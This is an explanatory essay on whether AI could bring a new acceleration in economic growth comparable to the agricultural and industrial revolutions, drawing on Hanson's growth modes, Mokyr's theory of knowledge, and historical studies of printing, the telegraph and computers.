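# Whether AI shares the mechanisms behind the agricultural and industrial accelerations of growth

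## Growth modes and what it would mean for AI to start a new one

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. The growth of world output has sped up enormously at least twice, first after people took up farming about ten thousand years ago, and again with the arrival of industry over the last few centuries. Some economists and forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring another acceleration of similar size. They could be right even if its causes differed from those of the earlier two, but farming and industry can serve as precedents for AI only if the causes are similar.

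### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at a steady rate doubles its output in a fixed number of years, called its doubling time. For low rates, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the growth rate. World output grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, the world economy would double every 20 to 23 years.

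To start a new growth mode, AI would have to shorten the economy's doubling time, which a one-time increase in output doesn't do. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year, and a new technology makes it 10% richer once, after which growth continues at 3%. The economy reaches every later level of output about three years early, but its doubling time is still 23 years.

### Hunting, farming and industry

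A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, and a growth-mode change is a rare shift to a much faster steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided the last two million years into three modes by fitting exponential curves to estimates of world output. The figures changed as he revised the paper, and those below come from the 3 May 2000 version.

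| Growth mode | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit | Doubling time, simpler fit | Yearly growth, simpler fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 4.7% |

The two fits give similar results for hunting and farming but different results for industry. In Hanson's preferred fit, an old mode and a new one can blend gradually, and the industrial mode overtakes the older economy only around 2020. The doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson saw around 2000 would then reflect a mixture of slower and faster growth, and would still be falling toward 6.3 years. The simpler fit adds the modes together and needs an extra term between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this term hard to interpret.

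Growth since then gives little support to the 6.3-year figure, so 15 years is the safer estimate of industry's doubling time. Hanson himself, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, described world growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady and saw little sign of a recent acceleration. Growth in 2025 and 2026 is too slow even for a 15-year doubling time, although high oil and gas prices are part of the reason this year.

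The early figures are reconstructions from population estimates. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than just population, over such a long period, and he relied mainly on numbers from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. Equitable Growth describes DeLong's method. In better-documented periods, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more output per head. If the same pattern held earlier, output can be estimated from population growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

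DeLong's estimates also show how long the change to industry took. *The Reality of Economic Growth* gives population and output per head for selected years. Multiplying the two gives total output, which doubled about every 950 years between 5000 BC and 1500, every 190 years between 1500 and 1800, every 38 years in the nineteenth century and every 26 years between 1900 and 1950. This pattern could reflect either one slow switch between two growth modes or continuous acceleration. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, leans towards continuous acceleration, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)", and names distinct growth modes as the main alternative.

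### Drivers and preconditions

People invented many things within each growth mode, but almost none of them changed the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson attributes this to diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little, and an economy has far more parts. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of economic activity, so a breakthrough confined to one of them cannot multiply the growth of the whole economy.

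A driver is the change that raised the growth rate. A precondition merely had to be in place. Human economic growth, as Hanson notes in the 1998 paper, seems to have had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. That animal was a precondition of farming, but it had lived by hunting for a very long time before anyone farmed, so its arrival cannot explain why growth sped up when it did. Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, puts writing and electronic computing in the same class: plausibly "important enabling factors, but not sufficient on their own". (A meta-innovation, in his usage, is an improvement in the process by which people make innovations and spread them.)

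Timing is the usual way to tell the driver of an acceleration from its preconditions, but it is imperfect. Hanson thinks that one final step probably set off each acceleration, but that this step may have needed several others before it. If an acceleration needs five things, the last to arrive looks like the driver partly because it came last. AI could therefore raise the growth rate itself, or it could be one more precondition for something that comes later.

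### Inputs, bottlenecks and productivity

Economists describe an economy's capacity with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The simplest versions have two inputs, labour and capital (such as machines and buildings). Capital is an accumulable factor, meaning people can increase it by reinvesting output. Land is a fixed factor, which investment cannot increase. Human labour counts as fixed in the short run, because raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years.

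How much a fixed factor matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give the examples of left and right shoes, and of bicycle frames and wheels. At the opposite extreme, the inputs are interchangeable.

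In a simple example, 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output, with the two inputs counting equally. The number of machines then increases tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

- With an elasticity of zero, output stays at 100.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1/machines + 1/workers), which comes to 182. It can never pass 200, however many machines the economy adds.
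- With an elasticity of one, output is the square root of machines times workers, or 316, and it has no ceiling, though each further machine adds less.
- With interchangeable inputs, output is the average of the two numbers, or 550, and each further machine adds as much as the last.

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, the scarce input limits total output. Trammell and Korinek report that most estimates for labour and capital, from a variety of places and periods, are below one. The same applies to the tasks that make up production. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that stay slow or costly "weak links", because they limit output however cheap the other tasks become.

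Output can also rise with no change in the inputs. If better methods let the same 100 machines and 100 workers produce 110 units instead of 100, total factor productivity has risen by 10%. The term covers all output growth that extra labour, capital or land does not explain. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses this distinction to separate two contributions of AI. As a new form of capital, AI adds to the stock of machines and moves the economy along its existing production function. As a source of productivity, it raises that function, so the same stock of capital yields more.

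A third possibility, that AI could change which inputs are fixed, matters more for growth modes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes the expected take-off in growth to an economy's ability to increase computing hardware per person, since it cannot increase human brains per person. In the example above, this would be like letting the number of workers grow along with the number of machines. Output would double whenever both doubled, and the ceiling of 200 would disappear.

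### Three senses of "the same kind of event"

Writers who compare AI with farming and industry often mean different things. Two accelerations can be alike in the size of their effect, the kind of constraint they remove, or the causal loop that drives them.

The least demanding way to compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions is by the size of the result, ignoring causes. Karnofsky did this in 2016 when he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition that *The Economics of p(doom)* adopts. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) notes that people sometimes use the industrial revolution as a measure of AI's consequences. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu also argued from size when he said that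 accelerations of roughly this order are perhaps "something of a historical norm".

The speedup required for a new growth mode is uncertain. By Hanson's rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. He concluded that a new mode of similar proportions would double the economy in a week to a month. But dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months; his shorter range follows only from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years. His other estimates vary even more. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced the first version of the paper with a range of one month to four years. The May 2000 version gives one to three weeks, and his later abstract refers to days. An economy that doubled every two years would fall only within the 1998 range, though it would be growing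 about ten times as fast as the world economy does now.

One way to compare growth modes is by what limited growth in each. Korinek (2024) makes this comparison most clearly, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the farming era, land was the bottleneck, and labour was reproducible because population could grow to whatever size the land could feed. Industry brought rapid technical progress and reproducible machines, and labour became scarce, which is why wages rose. AI that could do human work would make labour reproducible too. Korinek's sequence likens AI to industry, but it starts with farming and so does not cover the change from hunting to farming. It also allows for a new bottleneck after labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that this will be physical capital, while Korinek lists land, raw materials and perhaps energy among the inputs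 that may become more valuable.

The most demanding comparison concerns the causal loop by which growth feeds further growth. In the historical loop Karnofsky describes, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. AI would run the same loop if machine researchers took the place of the additional people. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a shorter loop that AI could also run, from capital to output and back to capital. This loop becomes possible once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, and it needs no new ideas.

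The same acceleration can resemble earlier ones by some of these comparisons and not by others. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate on its own. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it. An acceleration that came only from machines building machines would remove a constraint, as industry did, and might match industry in size, but it would depend little on the loop between people and ideas.

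### Two theses about AI

On one view, each great acceleration of growth came from a new way of accumulating and applying knowledge, and AI is the next. The writer Jason Crawford, in Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, describes a feedback process in which growth improves the mechanisms of growth, mostly in small steps but on rare occasions by reorganising civilisation. Hanson more narrowly credits the accelerations to better ways of spreading innovations, as opposed to creating them, and he admits that the causes of the recent ones are the hardest to establish. AI is an obvious candidate for such a series. Hanson pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that the owner of a machine mind could train a few machines intensively and then copy the best, so an education would cost no more than a software update.

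The opposing view is that an acceleration driven by AI would have different causes from those driven by farming and industry, even if its effects were as large. The economist Jakub Growiec (2022) classes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as revolutions in energy, and separates them from revolutions in learning. In his terms, they changed the hardware of production, the means of physical action, while AI changes the software, the instructions that direct the action. *Hardware and software* (2024) points out that all such instructions came from human brains until the digital computer. Hanson's own position partly supports this view. His forecast of very fast growth from machine intelligence rests chiefly on how quickly and cheaply factories could make machine workers. In 2022 he gave that as his main reason for doubting the forecast, because he saw a faster spread of innovations behind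 past accelerations but not behind this one.

The size of AI's effect is uncertain under both theses. If AI continues the series, the past 60-fold and 250-fold jumps are evidence about the next one. If AI would speed up growth through different mechanisms, those jumps are much less relevant, and a forecaster has to estimate the effect from how AI changes production and research.

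## Faster spread of knowledge as the common driver

Hanson makes the broadest case that the great accelerations were the same kind of event. He attributes each to a better way of spreading improvements, so AI would continue the series if it spread improvements even better.

### Hanson's four jumps

Hanson distinguishes innovation from meta-innovation, which is improvement in how people innovate. He argues that innovation is smooth, since even a big invention hardly changes the total, while meta-innovation has come in a few large jumps. Growth rates stayed roughly steady for very long periods, so for most of history people must have made almost no net improvement in how they innovate. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* counts four jumps in meta-innovation, the first long before humans existed.

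| Jump | New way of spreading improvements | Doubling time afterwards | Hanson's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Reproduction passes on useful traits | 30 million years (largest brain size) | Clear |
| Culture | Individuals copy the better behaviour of others | 250,000 years | Somewhat clear |
| Farming | Settled populations form one network of travel, trade and conquest | 1,000 years | Plausible, far from sure |
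| Industry | Distant experts share techniques through mathematics and Latin | 15 years | Least certain |

Genes pass a useful trait only to descendants, but anyone who sees a useful behaviour can copy it. This kind of copying brought about culture, which began the hunting mode. Hunting bands were few and scattered, so an improvement made by one band might never reach the others. Farmers lived closer together and stayed in one place, and Hanson suggests that this joined separate local networks for sharing knowledge into a single one. Seeds and tools could then pass from settlement to settlement across long distances. With industry, knowledge came to spread between people who worked on the same subject rather than between neighbours. A chemist in Paris could learn from a chemist in London even if nobody living between them knew any chemistry.

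Hanson's explanation is thus weakest for farming and industry, the two jumps that matter most as precedents for AI. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, further objected that farming and industry look more like improvements in energy production than in the spread of ideas. Another doubted that anyone can separate spreading innovations from creating them, since natural selection works through small variations that arise in copying, and people who copy a behaviour also change it slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long debated Hanson, gives more weight to improvements in whatever does the innovating.

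### Why spread can change a growth rate

Better spread of knowledge could raise output only once, or it could permanently raise the growth rate, as in the following example. Suppose 100 workshops each discover one improvement a year, no two discover the same one, and each improvement raises the output of any workshop that uses it by 0.1%. If the workshops never learn from each other, each grows by 0.1% a year and takes almost 700 years to double its output. If every improvement reaches every workshop, each gains 100 improvements a year, grows by about 10.5% a year and doubles its output in about seven years.

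In this example, the growth rate depends on how many workshops an improvement reaches and hardly at all on how fast it spreads. If improvements take ten years to arrive instead of one, each workshop still receives 100 a year and still doubles its output every seven years, but it reaches each level of output nine years later. Cutting the delay brings a one-time gain, and it raises the growth rate only if people discover more as a result, for instance because inventors can build on earlier discoveries sooner.

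Hanson's account of farming is mostly about knowledge reaching more people as isolated groups became connected. His account of industry involves both this wider reach and the way scientific discoveries build on one another.

### The growth of scientific journals

In his 2000 paper, Hanson offered some numerical evidence for the role of science. If a new growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, it should be visible before it dominates. He therefore looked for activities that were already growing before the industrial transition about as fast as the whole economy grew after it. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Between 1650 and 1750, the numbers of journals and scientific societies both doubled about every 30 years.

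At the faster pace, the number of journals would have grown about a thousandfold between 1750 and 1900. Rising wealth cannot easily explain the start of that growth, because the world economy was still growing slowly. But Hanson wrote that the figures support his idea "only weakly", because they show just a rough coincidence in timing and growth rates.

There are good reasons for Hanson's caution. The match depends on what one counts, because important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. A match was also easy to find, since his two fits gave industry a doubling time of either 6.3 or 15 years. And, as Hanson pointed out, many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, but almost all slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

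A count of journals also can't separate the spread of knowledge from its creation, because journal articles contribute to both. In 2000, Hanson named both as a possible key to industrial growth, and only later emphasized spread alone.

### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), the economic historian Joel Mokyr divides ideas into propositional knowledge, or knowing what is true of the world, and prescriptive knowledge, or knowing how to do things. Science improves technology, and technology gives scientists better instruments, which lead to more science. He describes this as a positive feedback loop that may keep growing without settling at a stable level.

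His main example is the steam engine. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then invented the vacuum pump, and this work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Technology also advanced science. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister corrected the blur and false colours of earlier microscopes, so biologists could see cells and bacteria clearly.

The loop matters for growth modes because Mokyr thinks other sources of growth fade. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) reproduces parts of the lecture's published text, in which he names capital accumulation, trade and better institutions as such sources. All three run into diminishing returns. For example, opening trade between two countries brings large gains, but each further cut in trading costs brings a smaller gain. Technological progress may avoid diminishing returns because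 new science makes new kinds of invention possible.

On this view, clever mechanics alone could not have sustained industrial growth. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, by tinkering, without any scientific theory. According to Econlib, Mokyr argued that such inventions would have been a one-off burst without advances in propositional knowledge. In the workshop example, science kept supplying improvements to spread.

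Knowledge also had to reach people who could use it. Scholars across Europe wrote to one another and read each other's work in what they called the Republic of Letters. MAS's *Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* summarises Mokyr's view that knowledge became easier to obtain in the eighteenth century because scholars increasingly treated it as a public good rather than a secret. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) adds that science and practice could correct each other more reliably once scientists insisted on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results.

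The geography of industrialization fits this theory. Mokyr observes in his *Weber Lecture* that almost all the countries that were rich and industrial by 1914 had taken part in the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that championed reason and science. He adds that such correlations prove nothing without a mechanism.

Even if Mokyr is right, his theory supports only half of Hanson's series. It explains the industrial acceleration but not the agricultural one, because the first farmers had nothing like the loop between scientists and instrument makers that it describes. The theory also depends on the creation of knowledge as much as its spread. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), Mokyr credits the institutions of the Enlightenment with increasing both the amount of knowledge and people's access to it.

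### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested part of Mokyr's theory on French cities. To measure how many people in each city followed science and technology, they used a publisher's secret list of subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment collection of scientific and technical knowledge. The list records 7,081 subscriptions in France to a cheaper edition of 1777–79, which still cost a carpenter about 26 weeks' wages.

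The two economists compared these subscriptions with population growth in 193 cities, using population as a stand-in for prosperity. From 1750 to 1850, as France industrialised, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% on average and cities without any by about 30%. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, so the economists also compared cities of similar size and location. Cities with subscribers still grew faster, by 0.15 to 0.25 log points (roughly 16% to 28%). Between 1700 and 1750, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant.

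Several checks suggest that technical knowledge in particular mattered. Neither literacy nor total book sales predicted city growth. The presence of noble families, a sign of wealth, predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, firms in regions with more subscribers were more productive, but only in industries where inventors were patenting many new techniques.

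The subscriptions themselves may have had no effect. Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat them as a sign of groups of educated people that had existed locally for generations, and cities that had scientific societies before 1750 also grew faster afterward. In a thesis, Rosenberger comes closer to testing access to knowledge by using differences in whether cities had booksellers with wholesale access to the publishers. Rosenberger concludes that encyclopedias did cause cities to grow.

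Before 1750, the educated groups were already there, but their cities did not grow noticeably faster than others. Growth sped up once there were new industrial techniques for these groups to adopt. This is the most telling result about what drove the acceleration, because it makes the groups look more like a precondition than a driver in the strict sense. They clearly helped determine where industry took hold, however. Squicciarini and Voigtländer call such knowledge a proximate driver and leave open whether culture, institutions or geography lay behind it. City growth also came largely from migration, so some of one city's gains may have been losses elsewhere.

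### Technical books in Japanese

Japan provides a sharper test because technical knowledge became available there within a few years. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

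Japanese readers were hardly better off at first, partly because their language lacked words for the new machines and processes. The government produced a large dictionary of technical terms and paid for translations; 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

Japan's exports changed at almost the same time. The country had opened to free trade in 1858 and begun sweeping political reforms in 1868, but in 1883 raw materials and other primary products still made up 80% of its exports. The share of manufactured goods then tripled in 13 years, to about 60%.

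Many other things changed in Japan in these decades, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched well because the patents described spinning machines and steam engines, while charcoal manuals matched poorly. If access to technical writing mattered, industries with a closer match should have grown faster once the books existed in Japanese.

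Between 1880 and 1910, an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 percentage points higher. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the surge in technical books. Countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages had a similar but weaker pattern, and other regions on average had none.

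This is strong evidence that written knowledge helped an existing growth mode spread to a new country. It is weaker evidence about how that mode began, because Japanese firms were adopting techniques that British inventors had patented decades before. The books also came last, after free trade and political reform, so they may look decisive partly because the other conditions were already in place. Juhász and colleagues accordingly write that access to technical knowledge may be a "necessary (although not sufficient)" condition.

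### Copying a trained model

Industry needed some skills that people could not learn from books. The people who installed, ran and repaired early machines had mostly learned their trade by working under a master, so French firms brought these workers over from Britain. Squicciarini and Voigtländer cite an estimate that more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century. The workers these artisans trained also needed years to learn, and so did the next generation.

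AI removes this need to start again because a trained model's skills are stored in a file of numbers, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. No human teacher can pass on a skill this way. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that people can already copy data easily but must each learn to apply it, and guessed that the next jump would come from machines that can be copied along with their ability to use what they know.

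Hanson did not draw that conclusion. When he listed possible new ways of spreading innovations in 2022, he mentioned a new kind of language, direct transfer of brain states, better economic incentives and new forms of social organisation, but said he did not know. He treated machine minds separately. *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by software copies of human brains, which doubles in weeks or months. He called this scenario a "substantial deviation from prior trends" because better spread of innovations was not what made it fast. He still thought it plausible, and acknowledged that he might be wrong about how well it fitted those trends.

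Some of his readers thought it fitted well. One argued that a firm that copies one factory's machine workers to staff a second has spread everything those workers know. Someone asked in reply what would happen if two factories each found a different improvement. Copying either factory's workers would spread only one improvement. To get both, someone would have to combine them, for example by training a new model on the experience of both factories. The machine workers could also write down their improvements for each other, as people do, so copying would add to the older ways of spreading knowledge without replacing them.

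Hanson's doubt is reasonable, because copying a machine worker both spreads a skill and adds a worker. Growth that came only from adding workers would have little in common with the connected settlements and specialist networks in Hanson's series.

The spread of skill alone might still raise the growth rate, depending on whether AI spreads skills that could not spread before. AI mainly shortens the time people need to find and understand knowledge that is already online, and a shorter delay by itself brings a one-time gain. But copies of a model that has skills now limited to a few experts could reach firms and countries that would never have had access to such an expert. Skills would then reach more people, as knowledge did when isolated groups were joined in Hanson's account of farming. The models' owners would have to allow this, because a company can decide who may use its model and at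 what price, whereas the knowledge that circulated in the Republic of Letters was increasingly free to all.

### Large models as a cultural technology

Some researchers class AI as a technology for spreading knowledge. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should think of large models as similar to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, rather than as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a large model condenses a vast amount of text and images in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application in effect draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas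 pass from mind to mind.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI fits Hanson's series better than his own machine minds do. That alone would not mean that AI makes growth faster, since Hanson counts writing and electronic computing among the inventions that left the growth rate unchanged. But Farrell and colleagues also point out that science grew out of new cultural technologies, including rapid mail, journals and peer review, and they think AI could speed science up further.

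They also warn that large models, which are most accurate in situations common in their training data, could make people's ideas more alike. In the workshop example, growth was fast because every workshop discovered something different. If all 100 relied on the same model and found the same improvement, each would grow by only 0.1% a year, however well the improvement spread. Farrell and colleagues suggest building systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other, which might preserve some variety.

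The comparison with print weakens as AI contributes more ideas of its own. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) held that language models help people acquire existing knowledge but "are not innovators themselves", a judgement about the models of that time. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accepted that much of what such models write has meaning only because people first gave the words meaning. They found it harder for that account to explain how a model can invent a new name for a new thing, which would make more sense if the model had limited beliefs and intentions. In science, Mokyr's examples include GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. A system that both creates and spreads knowledge fits Mokyr's loop, as an instrument for scientists and a source of discoveries, but it goes beyond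 the pattern Hanson describes.

AI may also work like earlier cultural technologies without starting a new growth mode. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) presents AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. If so, AI would resemble journals and print because it belongs to the same acceleration, and the resemblance would be no reason to expect another jump in growth.

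## Writing, printing, the telegraph and computers: information technologies that did not change the growth rate

If better ways of spreading knowledge started the farming and industrial modes, other great improvements in handling knowledge should have sped up growth too. But none of writing, printing, the telegraph and computers clearly began a new growth mode. Hanson concedes in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* that language, writing and electronic computing "did not actually seem to change the growth rate at the time".

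His list leaves out printing, which is the most debatable case. World output grew faster in the centuries after the first European presses, but it is unclear whether printing contributed much to this.

### Writing

People in southern Mesopotamia and Egypt began to write around 3200 BC. The Chinese had a script by about 1200 BC, and the peoples of Mesoamerica later developed their own. The earliest Mesopotamian tablets are mostly accounts, in which temple and palace officials recorded grain deliveries, herds and workers' rations. Most of the others are lists of words that trainee scribes copied. Stories and laws came centuries later, and for most of antiquity few people could read.

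Writing helped officials collect taxes and run large institutions, but it did little for ordinary farmers or potters. Craftsmen still taught their techniques by demonstration, so a better way of making pots reached hardly more potters than before.

DeLong's estimates of world output start about 7,000 years ago, some 2,000 years before writing. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum, reads them as showing fairly steady growth until the last few centuries. These figures rule out a jump in growth as large as those from farming or industry, but a small one could easily go undetected. If writing had raised yearly growth from 0.08% to 0.09%, the doubling time would have fallen from about 870 years to 770, and estimates of ancient populations are far too rough to show that change.

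### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* puts the doubling time of Western European book production at 104 years before printing and 43 years afterwards. According to *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the economics of printing also favoured shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers.

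Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, tested whether cities with presses prospered by comparing population growth in 205 European cities where printers had set up a press by 1500 with growth in similar cities without one. In the century before 1500, the printing cities had grown no faster than the others. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew faster by 0.19 log points, or about 21%, after allowing for differences such as size, ports and universities.

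Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Casting good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which early printers kept secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. This method gives a much larger effect, of about 78%. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg shows no such effect, which suggests that Mainz mattered because of printing.

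The 21% estimate is more believable than the 78% one. The larger estimate is barely statistically significant and implies that printing accounted for 68% of all city growth in the sixteenth century, compared with 18% for the smaller one.

The gains were greatest in ports, while in other cities the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Dittmar argues that printing taught people commercial skills, which were worth most where merchants could ship goods cheaply. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade, and Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. The benefits stayed local partly because books were heavy and easily damaged. Carrying them 360 kilometres added about 20% to their price.

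Printing looks more like a one-time gain for these cities than a lasting rise in their growth rate. Their lead over similar cities was 0.19 log points after one century, 0.26 after two and 0.30 after three, so almost two-thirds of it came in the first hundred years. Much of the growth came from migration, as it did in the French cities that subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*, so it was not all a gain for the country.

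### The share rule

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, puts a number on how little a breakthrough in one small industry does for the whole economy. In a competitive economy, an improvement in one industry raises total productivity by roughly the industry's share of spending multiplied by its own productivity gain:

contribution to total productivity growth ≈ share of spending × productivity growth in the industry

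If an industry accounts for 5% of spending and becomes 10% more productive, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive. The exact measure of the industry's share is its sales divided by national income. Economists call the result "first-order" because it is accurate for small gains, whereas a large gain can change the share.

In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) applied this weighting to English history. A copyist could write about 3,000 words a day, so one Bible took 136 days of work. Clark measured productivity in bookmaking by comparing craftsmen's wages with the price of a standard book. This productivity rose by 2.6% a year between the 1450s and the 1550s, or about 13-fold over the century. But books made up only about 0.02% of English national income in the first decade of the sixteenth century, and 0.11% by the 1550s.

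With the lower share, printing added 0.02% × 2.6%, or about 0.0005 percentage points, to yearly productivity growth. With the higher share, it added about 0.003 points. Even if books had made up 0.11% of income for the whole century, the 13-fold gain would have made the English economy only about 0.3% more productive by the end.

Clark's figures for the industrial revolution show the effect of a larger share. He rounded the shares, so the contributions do not exactly equal the products of the two preceding columns.

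| Industry in England | Productivity growth per year | Share of national income | Contribution, percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 1450s–1550s | 2.6% | 0.02–0.11% | 0.0005–0.003 |
| Cotton, 1760s–1860s | 2.4% | 6% | 0.18 |
| Transport, 1760s–1860s | 1.2% | 8% | 0.09 |
| Farming, 1760s–1860s | 0.3% | 30% | 0.07 |
| Iron and steel, 1760s–1860s | 1.4% | 1% | 0.02 |

Productivity grew slightly faster in book production than it later did in cotton. But cotton contributed almost half of the national productivity growth of 0.40% a year, because its share of the economy was at least 50 times as large as that of book production.

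Like books, clocks, glass and spectacles became much cheaper relative to wages, and nailmaking became about seven times as productive between the early thirteenth century and the late eighteenth. But most people bought few of these things, and Clark estimates that the real wages of farm workers rose by only a third between about 1300 and the mid-seventeenth century. Someone whose pay kept pace with farm wages, but who spent it as a modern professional does, would have become almost 2.5 times as well off over the same period. National growth can therefore be slow even when there is a good deal of invention.

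The calculation for printing leaves out whatever readers did with what they learned. If a merchant kept better accounts because of a printed manual, the gain is counted under trade rather than bookmaking. Such indirect gains should still appear in national productivity, but Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, and then grew by about 3% a decade until 1760. England is a poor place to look for early effects, though, since only 3 of the 165 English cities in Dittmar's data had a press by 1500.

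### The transatlantic telegraph

Until July 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship, so American cotton exporters had to decide how much to ship using out-of-date British prices. The telegraph cable that opened that month cut the delay to almost nothing.

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected cotton prices, shipments and the news available to traders from newspapers of the time. After the transatlantic telegraph cable opened, the gap between American and British prices became smaller and steadier. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) report that she estimated the average fall at 35%. Cotton exports rose, and they also varied more, as one would expect if exporters were responding to current demand. Steinwender estimates that the efficiency gain was worth 8% of the value of exports.

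That is a large benefit for a single change in how news travels, but it came only once. If a country exports a tenth of its output and gains 8% on those exports, it becomes 0.8% richer, which an economy growing at 3% a year achieves in about three months. The Richmond Fed likens the cable to early internet shopping, which made life insurance cheaper by letting customers compare prices. Both gains came from a better match between buyers and sellers.

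The telegraph is thus weak evidence against the knowledge account. It mainly shortened a delay, which by itself produces only a one-time gain. Its value also depended on other technologies. Andrabi and colleagues point out that earlier studies looked at trade across water, where merchants had efficient ships and could act on a price difference. In British India before the railways, a merchant might learn that grain was expensive in the next province but have no affordable way to send any there.

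### Computers and Solow's paradox

The lack of faster growth is hardest to explain for computers, because they became cheap so quickly and so many people use them. Conversable Economist reports an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has stayed close to the 2% yearly growth path it has followed since 1870.

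In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as Solow's paradox. American output per hour grew by almost 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, when firms were buying many computers.

Then growth picked up to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Computer and chip makers were improving their products very quickly, and retailers, wholesalers and banks had reorganised their work around computers. Some economists took this as the start of a new era. But growth fell to about 1.5% a year from around 2005, before the financial crisis and just as the internet was reaching most of the world.

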